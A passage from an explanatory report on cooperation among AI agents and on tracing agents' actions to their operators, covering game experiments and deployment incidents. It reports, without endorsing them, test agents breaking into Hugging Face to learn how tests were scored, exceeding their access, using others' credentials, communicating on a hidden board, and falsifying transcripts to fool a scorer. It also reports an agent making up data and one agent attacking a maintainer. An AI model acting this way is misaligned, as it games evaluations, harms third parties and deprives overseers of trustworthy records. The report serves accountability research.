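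Each group ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Some groups also contained one or two committed cooperators, simple programs that always contributed everything. In the baseline, with anonymous feedback and no committed cooperators, contributions started at around 55% of wealth and fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Making individual contributions public almost exactly cancelled this decline. One committed cooperator had about the same effect, and two turned the decline into a slow rise.

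Of the experiments with AI agents described here, this one comes closest to comparing individual records with a group total. Individual records helped, as the theory suggests, but probably for a different reason. The agents could not fine or exclude a free rider. They could respond only by contributing less themselves, and they could do that knowing only the group average. Half of the groups also knew that the game would end after ten rounds, and purely self-interested agents in those groups would never contribute, with or without records. The records may instead have given the agents generous examples to copy, or prompted them to act as they had learned to act when watched. The other half of the groups expected the game to continue indefinitely, but the paper does not separately estimate the effect of that expectation.

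The committed cooperators also gave the other agents a chance to free-ride. Hu and colleagues asked each agent to predict the others' average contribution. In groups with committed cooperators, agents contributed less relative to these predictions, even though total contributions held up better. But GPT-4.1 gave more than it expected from others when contributions were public and there were two committed cooperators.

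The researchers then tested whether cooperation lasted by having each agent play a single round with nine strangers. The new groups had no committed cooperators, and agents had no record of past contributions, only a summary of the beliefs they had formed. The number of committed cooperators in an agent's old group no longer made a significant difference overall. DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 4 of its 10 tokens, and Gemini remained generous. GPT-4.1 contributed very little unless it came from a public group with two committed cooperators.

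Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had adapted to their circumstances without adopting a norm of cooperation. That seems right, but the test is harsh because a single round with strangers removes any prospect of future cooperation. An agent that cooperates only with cooperators would also have reason to stop. Operators of a shared service should still expect cooperation to fade if they switch off the records that supported it.

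### Repetition, reputation and contracts

Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, a benchmark that keeps the models and games the same and changes the arrangement under which the models interact. Six language models played one another in five games and made more than 50,000 decisions. The scores below are averages over four social dilemmas, where 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative result.

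| Arrangement | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents meet once | 0.07 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet over several rounds | 0.59 |
| Reputation, short record | New partners see an agent's recent interactions | 0.32 |
| Reputation, long record | New partners also see the interactions of its former partners, and of their partners | 0.23 |
| Mediation | Agents can let a third party choose for them, depending on who else does so | 0.70 |
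| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 0.80 |

The rise from 0.07 to 0.59 is the best evidence that current models cooperate more when their actions have later consequences. But CoopEval doesn't vary δ, the chance of another round, so it can't show how cooperation depends on it. It also can't separate the effect of possible retaliation from the benefit of getting to know a partner.

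In theory, reputation should support cooperation too. Tewolde and his co-authors proved that each of these arrangements can make cooperation an equilibrium whenever it would leave all players better off than some equilibrium of the single round. In practice, agents did much worse when they had records about strangers than when they met the same players repeatedly, and in their reasoning they expressed far more uncertainty about what the other player would do.

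Agents did worse with the long record than with the short one, perhaps because the extra detail confused them. This happened even though a long record can show what an agent's partner had done before. With only a short record, an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat can look like a cheat itself. Tewolde also points out that agents had no way to agree on how to interpret a record. Kandori's labels avoid this problem because everyone in his model knows how to treat someone who carries one. A provider that wants records to influence agents would probably do better to publish a simple status with a clear rule than a complete history.

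Ren, Fu and colleagues are more optimistic about reputation, as the title of their 2026 paper suggests: *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). The two positions are compatible, because CoopEval tests only two versions of reputation and others may work better.

Contracts did best, and they rely heavily on attribution. A contract that makes defectors pay works much like the fines in the ten-agent example, because nobody can collect the payment without knowing who defected. CoopEval assumes perfect records, so it doesn't show how well contracts would work if some defections were missed and some agents were falsely accused.

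Tewolde also simulated what happens when models that earn more become more common. Without any arrangement, the score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out. The score rose to 0.99 with repetition and to almost exactly 1 with contracts or mediation. Competition between agents can therefore strengthen cooperation when the arrangement already rewards it.

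### Do agents plan for later rounds?

An agent may defect because it places little value on later rounds, or because it doesn't think about them. Jung and colleagues found signs of the second reason in Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. In 30-round games, it often considered only the current round. It reasoned that if the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting is always better. This is correct for a single round, but it ignores how the partner will react.

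The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total. Qwen had cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous programmed opponents than with exploitative ones, and the added sentence raised this gap to 80 points. It had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which cooperated slightly more with the exploitative opponents with or without it. The payoffs and the number of rounds stayed the same, so the sentence must have changed how Qwen accounted for later rounds rather than how much was at stake in them.

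All the repeated games in this study had a known last round, so the study can't show how a known ending affects cooperation. People in such games often cooperate until shortly before the end and then defect. The models did not follow this pattern consistently. Some defected early, and others switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting.

Shared resources provide another test of planning. In GovSim, an influential simulation by Piatti and colleagues (2024), groups of language-model agents draw on a renewable resource. Most groups failed to preserve it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used a similar setting to study when newer models deplete a resource.

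In their experiment, four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 each manage one user's electricity supply for 24 rounds. After using its own daytime surplus, each user is 2.75 kWh short every night. The agent can switch off some of the demand or request energy from a shared reserve, and the public grid covers whatever is still missing. The reserve renews itself every day, fastest when it is half full. Agents know how full it is, but they can't communicate, see one another's requests or tell when the run will end. They are told to keep their own supply going and warned that heavy use can reduce what the reserve provides later.

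The researchers varied how quickly the reserve renewed itself. When it could replace at least 11 kWh a day, the four users' combined shortfall, all three models kept it at or very near a sustainable level. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, it was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. The agents could have prevented this by each saving about half a kilowatt-hour per night. Instead, averaged over the three models, they requested a total of about 11 kWh a round during the first 12 rounds, roughly their whole shortfall. The effects came later, and at least 93% of the energy from the grid was used in the second half of the run.

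Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what self-interested users would do at different discount factors (δ). At δ = 0.95, such users would preserve the reserve even without seeing one another's requests, but at δ = 0.90 they would drain it. The models' results resembled the calculations for values between 0.90 and 0.92, although the runs themselves did not use δ. The researchers stress that they have not measured the models' patience, because agents that planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve renews itself would produce the same result.

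For Gemini, poor planning seems to have been a large part of the problem. More reasoning effort cut the reserve's average shortfall below its most productive level from 46% to 10%, but GPT and Grok did not improve. The newer models did better than GovSim's in one respect, because they reliably preserved a resource that could meet their needs. They still failed when preserving it required a small sacrifice.

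### Large groups that see only a total

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept visibility the same. Every agent saw only how many members of its group had cooperated in the previous round. The researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to be either selfish or public-spirited, and the models described strategies in words before turning them into code. Running code is much cheaper than asking a model for every decision, so the researchers could test groups of up to 256 agents.

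They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users whose agents earned more. The table shows the groups' final results on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster if at least half contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Shared renewable resource | 91% | 15% |

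This resembles the theoretical result that a total carries less information about each agent as the group grows. It is only weak evidence for that result, because no group had individual records for comparison and the incentives also changed with group size. In the public good game, a contributor gets back half its contribution in a group of four, but only 3% in a group of 64. A better test would give some large groups individual records and a way to exclude offenders.

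Jung and colleagues also studied groups without individual records. Five agents played ten-round matches in pairs, and knew about earlier matches only through anonymous counts of past choices. When two of the five were instructed to cooperate persistently, cooperation among the other three rose by 9 percentage points in reasoning models but fell by 10 points in non-reasoning models. So committed cooperators do not always increase cooperation among other agents, and may be easy to exploit.

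Stronger reasoning also has mixed effects. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models became free riders in repeated public goods games. More reasoning may mainly make an agent better at pursuing the incentives it notices, which helps the group only if the agent also notices the later consequences of its actions.

### Capacity that nobody uses

Groups can also waste a shared resource when nobody is tempted to cheat. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave agents one job each and two servers to run them on. The larger server had failed and recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable. In the main test, nine jobs remained with one round left before the deadline. The larger server could complete six jobs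 and the smaller one two. All nine agents saw a record showing that the larger server had just completed a job.

GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 relied on the record and sent all or nearly all of their requests to the larger server, so about six jobs succeeded and the smaller server stood almost idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs on average. If each agent had chosen the larger server with 74% probability, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs.

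Better attribution would not solve this problem. All nine agents made reasonable use of correct evidence and broke no rule, so a log of every request would reveal nobody to punish. Nor did the agents' own interests conflict with the group's. When all nine choose the larger server, each has a two-thirds chance of success, while an agent that switched to the smaller one would be certain to succeed. But the agents had the same information and couldn't communicate, so they had no way to decide which of them should switch.

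Giving each agent a different random number helped some models, even without instructions on how to use it. Average completions rose from 6.0 to 7.25 for Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 for Gemini. When all agents in a group received the same number, Sol completed 5.1 jobs and Gemini 5.5. Haiku ignored the numbers, but it completed about 7.5 jobs under a rule that agents with low numbers use the smaller server and all others use the larger one. A provider could achieve the same result by assigning requests to servers itself.

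The groups with a shared number also give a real example of linked mistakes. Seventeen of Sol's 24 groups sent every request to the larger server, while the other seven sent most of theirs to the smaller one. Auditors should therefore record which messages agents received, as well as which model they run on.

### Instructions, tests and imaginary payoffs

An agent's instructions can affect cooperation far more than whether others see its actions. In Willis and colleagues' four-player public good game, strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote under public-spirited instructions cooperated 67% of the time, while those it wrote under selfish instructions cooperated 9% of the time. The public record in Jung and colleagues' experiment made a difference of at most 12 percentage points. This comparison is rough because the models and games differ, but it is another reason to direct sanctions at operators,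 who write the instructions.

Agents may also react to meaningless information. In a follow-up to CoopEval, Tewolde and his colleagues gave agents a score for how similar they were to their partners. Cooperation generally rose with the score, and it made little difference whether the score was based on a meaningful comparison or arbitrary. Agents might likewise trust a reputation score without checking whether it is reliable, which would make false scores more dangerous.

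Models may behave well because they suspect a test. Perrault and Wilder counted how often a model's stated reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test or simulation. GLM 5.3 did so in 19% of baseline responses, 27% when actions were public and 46% under repeated evaluation. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 were 4%, 5% and 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it in 4 of 400 responses across all settings. The repeated evaluation prompt explicitly describes the situation as an evaluation, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still know about it. Some of GLM's extra generosity in the public setting could be an attempt to pass a suspected test.

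Perrault and Wilder reply that language models constantly infer what people expect of them, and that the models' behaviour matters whatever the reason. This is a good reply if real deployments contain the same cues. In the experiments, though, the prompt mentions visibility just before the agent chooses. A background log can't influence an agent that doesn't know about it. Operators who want records to deter their agents directly would have to tell the agents about the records, and perhaps remind them.

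It is also unclear whether the payoffs motivate the models. A model's credits exist only in the prompt, unlike the real money people take home from experiments, though the models in Perrault and Wilder's experiment did consistently prefer more credits to fewer. The choices about work are more convincing because they don't require a model to care about imaginary money, and Sol also became more generous in those choices when its actions were public. But the threat of exclusion may not deter every agent. Claude Fable 5.1 was willing to accept its own shutdown for another agent's benefit, so it might not mind losing access to a service.

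In a real service, the operator would care if its agent lost access, because it would lose money. Most of these experiments leave out the operator. The exception is the simulation by Willis and colleagues, where users could change their agents' instructions after seeing what others earned. In groups of 64, where agents saw only the number of cooperators, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish instructions.

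## How well are agents' actions traced in deployments today?

How well anyone can trace an agent's action depends mostly on who holds the records. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the rules that all the interacting agents share.

| Setting | Common rules | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation runs every agent and sets the rules | That organisation |
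| Federated governance | Several organisations accept the same terms, for example those of a marketplace | Each organisation logs its own agents, and the marketplace may log what passes between them |
| Open environments | None that bind everyone | Each party sees only its own side |

An organisation's agent may interact with other parties' agents even if the organisation didn't plan for it. For example, a company that builds a help-desk agent for human customers may think it controls the only agent involved. If a customer uses an agent to contact the help desk, the company has no log of what happens on the customer's side.

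### One organisation with all the logs

Tracing is easiest within one organisation, partly because most current deployments are simple. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found none that had deliberately connected agents across several business functions. When several agents handle a customer's query in turn, often only one is active at a time, and it passes the whole context to the next. Coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel are an exception.

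Even complete logs may not settle which agent was at fault. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The logs show what o3 and Sonnet each did, but neither alone would have caused the whole failure.

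The agents might have stopped sooner if the file had carried a label showing who created it and on what evidence, as Reid and colleagues suggest. The organisers banned o3 after it had spread false information for months. This targeted punishment was easy to carry out because the organisers had the records and the authority to act on them.

An organisation that runs every agent can also protect a shared resource directly, by capping how often each agent calls a service or how many sub-agents it starts. But it can't apply these caps fairly if the agents share one set of credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company had this problem in July 2026. It was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment where agents could fetch software from an internal store, and many of them used the same credential. Agents also used the store to leave messages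 for one another, which OpenAI had not intended.

Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the store unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, but the shared credential did not identify the agents responsible. Investigators also found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials, in effect punishing them collectively. It also stopped giving the shared credential to new agents.

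### Who broke into Hugging Face?

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the tests were scored. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. It said that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible but that it didn't know which model they ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whom to accuse, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

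Hugging Face had plenty of evidence of what the agents did, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But the agents had used some Hugging Face users' credentials, which someone had left exposed on the internet, so the account names on those actions pointed to people who presumably had nothing to do with the attack.

OpenAI had records of its own agents but did not yet know that they had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems, which at first seemed unrelated to the breach.

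On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the attack. In its own investigation, it had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the breach.

Identifying the operator therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in, but only about one day from OpenAI's alert. The two companies could match their evidence quickly once they compared it. The alert was partly luck, because it came from separate activity inside OpenAI rather than from the attack on Hugging Face. An operator that wanted to hide its involvement could also have kept quiet.

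OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Staff correctly traced it to a particular test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a failure to act on several warning signs. The June case shows that correct attribution may not prevent anything if the people who receive the finding don't recognise its importance.

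### Which of OpenAI's agents did it?

Once the companies knew the operator, investigators could ask which agent instances had taken part. The best account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and transcripts.

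About 63,000 messages and 6,000 files were recovered from the message board. The agents signed their messages with names they had made up, often based on their tasks. Two agents with the same task chose names beginning with PHASEONE, so a name did not reliably identify who had written a message.

The transcripts were much more useful because each one records a single instance's reasoning and tool calls, whatever name or credential the instance used. OpenAI provided about 1,300 of them, most of which it had found by searching for references to the message board. With these, the investigators could match a message to the action that produced it.

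To check what share of the relevant agents they had, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, so the records covered a little over 90% of the activity. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

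This shows that investigators can attribute actions to individual instances even when more than a thousand agents interact. But the analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading, and some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule this out.

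The agents had also tampered with some of the transcripts. At least 96, or about 7%, contain tool calls in which the agent ran a different command from the recorded one or changed the output. The tampering was aimed at an automated scorer, but the same technique could hide actions from human investigators. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. Subtler forgeries might have escaped notice, so the coverage figures, which rely on these transcripts, may be inaccurate.

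Identifying the instances did not reveal one agent responsible for the whole attack. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them on the board. The next day, after agents had found a way to extract data, hundreds of others joined the attack. If the first agent had never run, another might well have found the same credentials. It would be wrong to blame the first agent for the whole attack, or to divide the blame equally among the 700.

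By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work that used the research model's family, without trying to separate the instances responsible from the others. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Shutting down the whole family was sensible, since other copies of the model might have behaved the same way. To decide what to switch off, OpenAI only needed to attribute the actions to the model, which it could do weeks before the investigators published their findings about instances.

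### Several organisations under agreed rules

OpenAI and Hugging Face had to connect their records by hand. Reid and colleagues call this kind of gap between records a broken attribution chain, and think organisations can now prevent it by agreeing on common identifiers and signed logs in advance. There is little experience to judge this by, because many agents that deal with other companies still have a person on the other side. For example, the company Pactum provides agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people negotiate for the suppliers.

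Tracing is further along in payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets holders of certain bank cards authorise an agent to buy things for them. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the bank that issued the card can each see that an agent made the purchase. Reid and colleagues list Agent Pay under open environments, but it seems closer to federated governance, because all the parties have accepted the card network's rules.

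Attribution is easier for Agent Pay than for most systems because a card payment already identifies an account holder, so Agent Pay only has to add that an agent acted for that person. However, it covers only the payment. If an agent overloads a shop's website with requests before buying something, the payment record won't show this, and if the agent never buys anything, there will be no payment record.

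Most of the measures Reid and colleagues propose against overuse of a shared resource have to come from the common framework, because no participant can restrain the others. The framework can set quotas or charge for use, but both require measuring how much each participant uses. It can also install a circuit breaker that slows or pauses the service when total use passes a threshold.

A circuit breaker doesn't need attribution, but it is a collective punishment with the same weaknesses as the shutdowns in the ten-agent example. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the threshold secret so that agents can't game it. Secrecy would make it harder for agents to overdraw just below the threshold, but it would also make it harder for honest operators to know how much restraint is enough. Quotas for each account are a better routine control, and the circuit breaker should be reserved for emergencies.

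Even in a well-run framework, an organisation may know everything about its own agents and not notice that they are part of a larger pattern involving other participants' agents. Reid and colleagues therefore want participants to share incident reports and pool their monitoring data. If participants pool only totals, though, they will be able to detect more problems but not attribute them.

### Open environments

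Reid and colleagues count work on a shared open-source project as federated governance, because contributors accept the project's rules. Under matplotlib's rules, the maintainer Scott Shambaugh could reject an AI agent's code without knowing who ran the agent. But in February 2026 the agent published an attack on him outside the project, where the maintainers' decisions had no force.

Shambaugh knew only an account name until the operator apparently came forward. Hugging Face also couldn't link the actions to an operator at first, but OpenAI was investigating its own agents, preserved the evidence and contacted Hugging Face. When an unknown person runs an agent on a private computer, the victim may have nobody to compare records with.

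Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to the agents they host, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer, and nobody can force their operators to adopt identifiers. Reid and colleagues conclude that a significant share of agents have no verifiable identity.

An account on Moltbook, the social network for agents, may reveal little about who is behind it. The site had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind them. If those people were behind all the accounts, each would have had about 88 on average, and a limit on each account would do little to limit each person. According to another disclosure, anyone could edit existing posts without logging in, so the name on a post did not prove who had written its current text.

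An agent may also be mistaken about whom it is acting for. *Agents of Chaos*, the study in which an agent deleted its owner's mail server, also found that agents were vulnerable to identity spoofing, where one person poses as another. A deceived agent may record an impostor's instruction as its owner's, so anyone using its log would trace the action to the right agent but the wrong principal.

Shared resources are especially hard to protect in this setting. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that works well when it has only a few rivals, but six months later may be competing with dozens of agents from many providers for the same scarce slots. Its operator can limit how often it makes requests, but the other operators may not do the same.

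### How quickly can attribution work?

The Hugging Face intrusion is unusually well documented, so it is possible to put dates on each level of attribution.

| Question | Who answered it | Date in 2026 | Days since the break-in began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI agents do it? | Hugging Face | 16 July (published) | 5 |
| Who operated them? | OpenAI and Hugging Face | 20 July | 9 |
| Which models did they run on? | OpenAI | 21 July (published) | 10 |
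| Which instances took part? | Wijk and colleagues | 26 August (published) | 46 |

OpenAI was both the operator and the principal, so identifying one also identified the other. Legal responsibility was still unsettled after OpenAI's announcement. The head of Hugging Face said he believed there had been no malicious intent, but The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability.

These dates don't show how fast attribution usually is. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases mostly contain failures that became visible from outside, while organisations often don't disclose those they discover internally. The databases may therefore be missing many quick, successful traces. They also omit cases in which nobody noticed that an agent had done anything wrong.

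A delay of nine days doesn't necessarily ruin deterrence. Suppose that the ten operators always identify an overdrawer, but only after D rounds, and then exclude its agent permanently. The agent can gain 2 in each of the first D rounds, which is worth 2(1 − δᴰ)/(1 − δ). It then loses 2 in every later round, which costs it 2δᴰ/(1 − δ). Restraint pays when the loss is at least as large as the gain, and this simplifies to

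δᴰ ≥ 1/2.

Earnings at the time of exclusion must be worth at least half as much to the operator as earnings today. A company that expects to use a service for years easily meets this condition with a delay of nine days, however short the rounds are, but an operator that needs the service for only one day does not. The condition also assumes that the group eventually identifies the operator.

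## How can an agent's actions be tied to it in advance?

It took nine days to identify the operator behind the Hugging Face intrusion, partly because the agents' requests carried other people's credentials. If every agent had to present a credential that named its operator, a service could identify the operator as soon as a request arrived. Engineers have done this for ordinary software for years. It is harder for agents because they pass work to one another, often across companies, and each handoff can break the link to the person who asked for the work.

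### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

Chan and colleagues propose three kinds of infrastructure for attribution. One of them, identity binding, links an agent or its actions to an existing legal person. Someone has to confirm who that person is, then attach the identity to the agent. A bank confirms a customer's identity when it opens the account, so that step is already done when the customer's agent signs in.

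The link doesn't have to be public. A number plate lets the police find a car's owner without telling other drivers who it is. A trusted intermediary could likewise hold the names of the people behind agents and release one only for a lawsuit, or confirm only that some real person is responsible. Binding identifies the person behind an agent, but that person may not be to blame for everything it does. If the identity information is stored as metadata, anyone who forwards the agent's output can remove it.

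Certification attaches claims to an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has or how it handles sensitive data. For the ten agents that share a service, a useful certificate would state that an agent can't send more than 100 requests a minute. A certificate proves that someone vouched for the claim, so it is only as reliable as the certifier's checks. Nobody can currently verify some of the most interesting claims, such as that an agent will never break a certain rule. Other claims go out of date as the agent keeps running. The service must also check that the certificate belongs to the instance it is dealing with.

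Certifiers can also be useless. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman (2009), whom they cite, found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Presumably the worst sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and operators of badly behaved agents would have the same reason to seek out a lax certifier.

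An agent ID uniquely identifies one agent instance and can also carry that instance's certificates and the identities bound to it. It would let two services discover that the same agent had caused trouble at both. Existing identifiers do this poorly, because an airline can't identify an agent from a hotel's access token, and an internet address may change or be shared by many users. An agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. Attackers can also steal IDs, and if they learn which services an agent uses, they can plant malicious instructions there.

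### Following one booking

Suppose Dana asks her assistant, run by company A, to book a hotel room in Lisbon from 2 to 4 May for at most €200 a night. The assistant passes the job to a travel agent program run by company B, which books the room with the hotel.

Dana first has to delegate her authority by signing in on the hotel's website and approving the request. The hotel then issues a delegation token, a short digital record that allows A's assistant to book one room for Dana at up to €200 a night and expires in an hour. Many such tokens follow OAuth, a standard that lets people give software limited access to an account without sharing their password. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, already uses OAuth.

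The hotel puts a digital signature on the token so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The hotel has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it can give to anyone. It calculates the signature from the private key and the exact text of the token. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the text. If someone changes €200 to €900, the check fails. Producing a valid signature without the private key is practically impossible.

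The assistant also needs a credential of its own to show that it is the agent named in the token. The platform that runs the assistant can issue one because it knows which program it started. These credentials often last only minutes or hours, so a thief can't use them for long. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offers short-lived tokens that let software sign in to outside services without long-term credentials.

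B's program should then use token exchange, an extension to OAuth, to trade the first token for one of its own. The new token records that B's program acts for A's assistant, which acts for Dana. It can grant fewer permissions than the first token but shouldn't grant more.

B's program signs the booking request with its own private key and sends the request with the token. The hotel checks its signature on the token, the expiry time, the price, and whether the agent named in the token signed the request. If every check passes, the hotel books the room and logs the request, the token and the result.

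A tamper-evident log makes it possible to notice later changes. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Finding two texts with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The hotel calculates the fingerprint of each entry from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁).

If someone edits entry 500, its fingerprint and every later one stop matching. The hotel could still rewrite the whole log and recalculate every fingerprint, so it needs to regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor. A variant arranges the fingerprints in a tree. The hotel can then prove that Dana's booking is in a log of a million entries by revealing about 20 fingerprints (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20), without revealing any other booking.

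### Where the chain breaks

The simplest way to lose attribution is to give an agent the user's password instead of delegating authority to it. Biometric Update's *Indicio*, about an identity company of that name, describes a hypothetical traveller, Sarah, who lets her household's AI assistant use her frequent-flyer login. The assistant then spends 120,000 of her miles on a booking she never approved. Her husband may have asked it about flights, or a hacker may have taken over the account, but the airline knows only that the booking came through Sarah's login.

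An agent impersonates a customer when it appears to be that customer. According to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026), nothing in such a session records that an agent was involved. Under delegation, every token and log entry lists the customer and the agent separately. Some companies have responded to impersonation by blocking agents. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, in September 2026, and JPMorgan Chase stopped outside agents from directly accessing customer accounts in October.

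Shared keys cause a similar problem within a company. If all of company A's assistants sign with the same key, the hotel can identify A but not which assistant acted. This may be all the hotel needs, since the operator is usually the better target for sanctions. But A needs its own records to find the faulty assistant, as OpenAI discovered when its agents used a shared credential to overload an internal store.

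If someone steals an agent's credential, the log attributes the thief's actions to the agent. Many tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A safer design ties the token to the agent's private key and requires the agent to prove it has that key. A thief who copies only the token can't use it, although one who takes over the whole agent still can.

If a signature covers too little of a request, someone can copy it and reuse it on another. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a protocol in which a minimal signature covers the website's name but not the page or the action. Anyone who sees B's program sign a harmless price check could attach that signature to a different request to the same hotel until it expires. They recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and advise agents to sign the action and the page as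 well. To protect the details of a booking, an agent must also sign a fingerprint of the request's contents.

Handoffs are harder to protect because they involve two companies. If A's assistant forwards its bearer token, the hotel may attribute the booking to the assistant and never learn that B's program exists. If B's program uses its own account with the hotel and keeps no record of who asked for the room, the booking can be traced only to B. Token exchange prevents both failures, but only if A, B and the hotel all support it.

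A tamper-evident log also can't correct an entry that was false from the start. In the Hugging Face case, some agents disguised their tool calls, and a chain of fingerprints would have preserved the disguised versions. The log doesn't reveal events that nobody recorded either, because an entry that was never written breaks no fingerprint. Records are therefore more reliable if the platform or the receiving service writes them instead of the agent, and if both sides of a handoff keep a copy.

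### What the current schemes identify

Web Bot Auth, the protocol that Meunier and Major describe, identifies an agent's provider. The provider publishes its public keys at a web address, and its agents sign their requests and include that address. A website that receives one fetches the keys and checks the signature. It can then limit or block the address, much as websites now block internet addresses. Providers can replace their keys without losing their record, because the record is tied to the web address.

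Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at a given address signed the covered parts of the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A provider with a bad record can also move to a new address, so the protocol doesn't solve the problem of easily replaced pseudonyms. If several parties sign the same request, their signatures show that each of them handled it, but not that one delegated authority to another.

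Careless checking can lead a website to blame an innocent provider, B, for an attacker's request. Suppose the site stores every key it fetches but not where each key came from. An attacker first visits under its own address, so the site stores its key. The attacker then sends a second request signed with the same key but naming B's address. The site finds the stored key, confirms that the signature is valid, and attributes the request to B. B can't notice or prevent this, because the site never contacts B's address. The draft therefore requires websites to look up keys by address and key together.

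Workload identities work at a finer level. SPIFFE is a standard for giving each workload, or running piece of software, a cryptographic identity. AWS uses it in a preview from late 2026 that can tell apart agents operating under the same access role, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. The service that runs a workload confirms its identity, and AWS's activity log can then attribute actions to that workload. This would have helped in OpenAI's shared-credential case. However, AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes an agent's identity as persisting across deployment environments. Such an identity may outlast any single instance, so an operator may also need to log each run to know which one failed.

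Delegation schemes record whom the agent acts for. One is the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, an open standard from Meta and the customer-service company Sierra. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md, dates the announcement to 6 October and the first draft, version 0.1, to 9 October. OpenAI, Visa and 33 other organisations have joined as design partners, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*.

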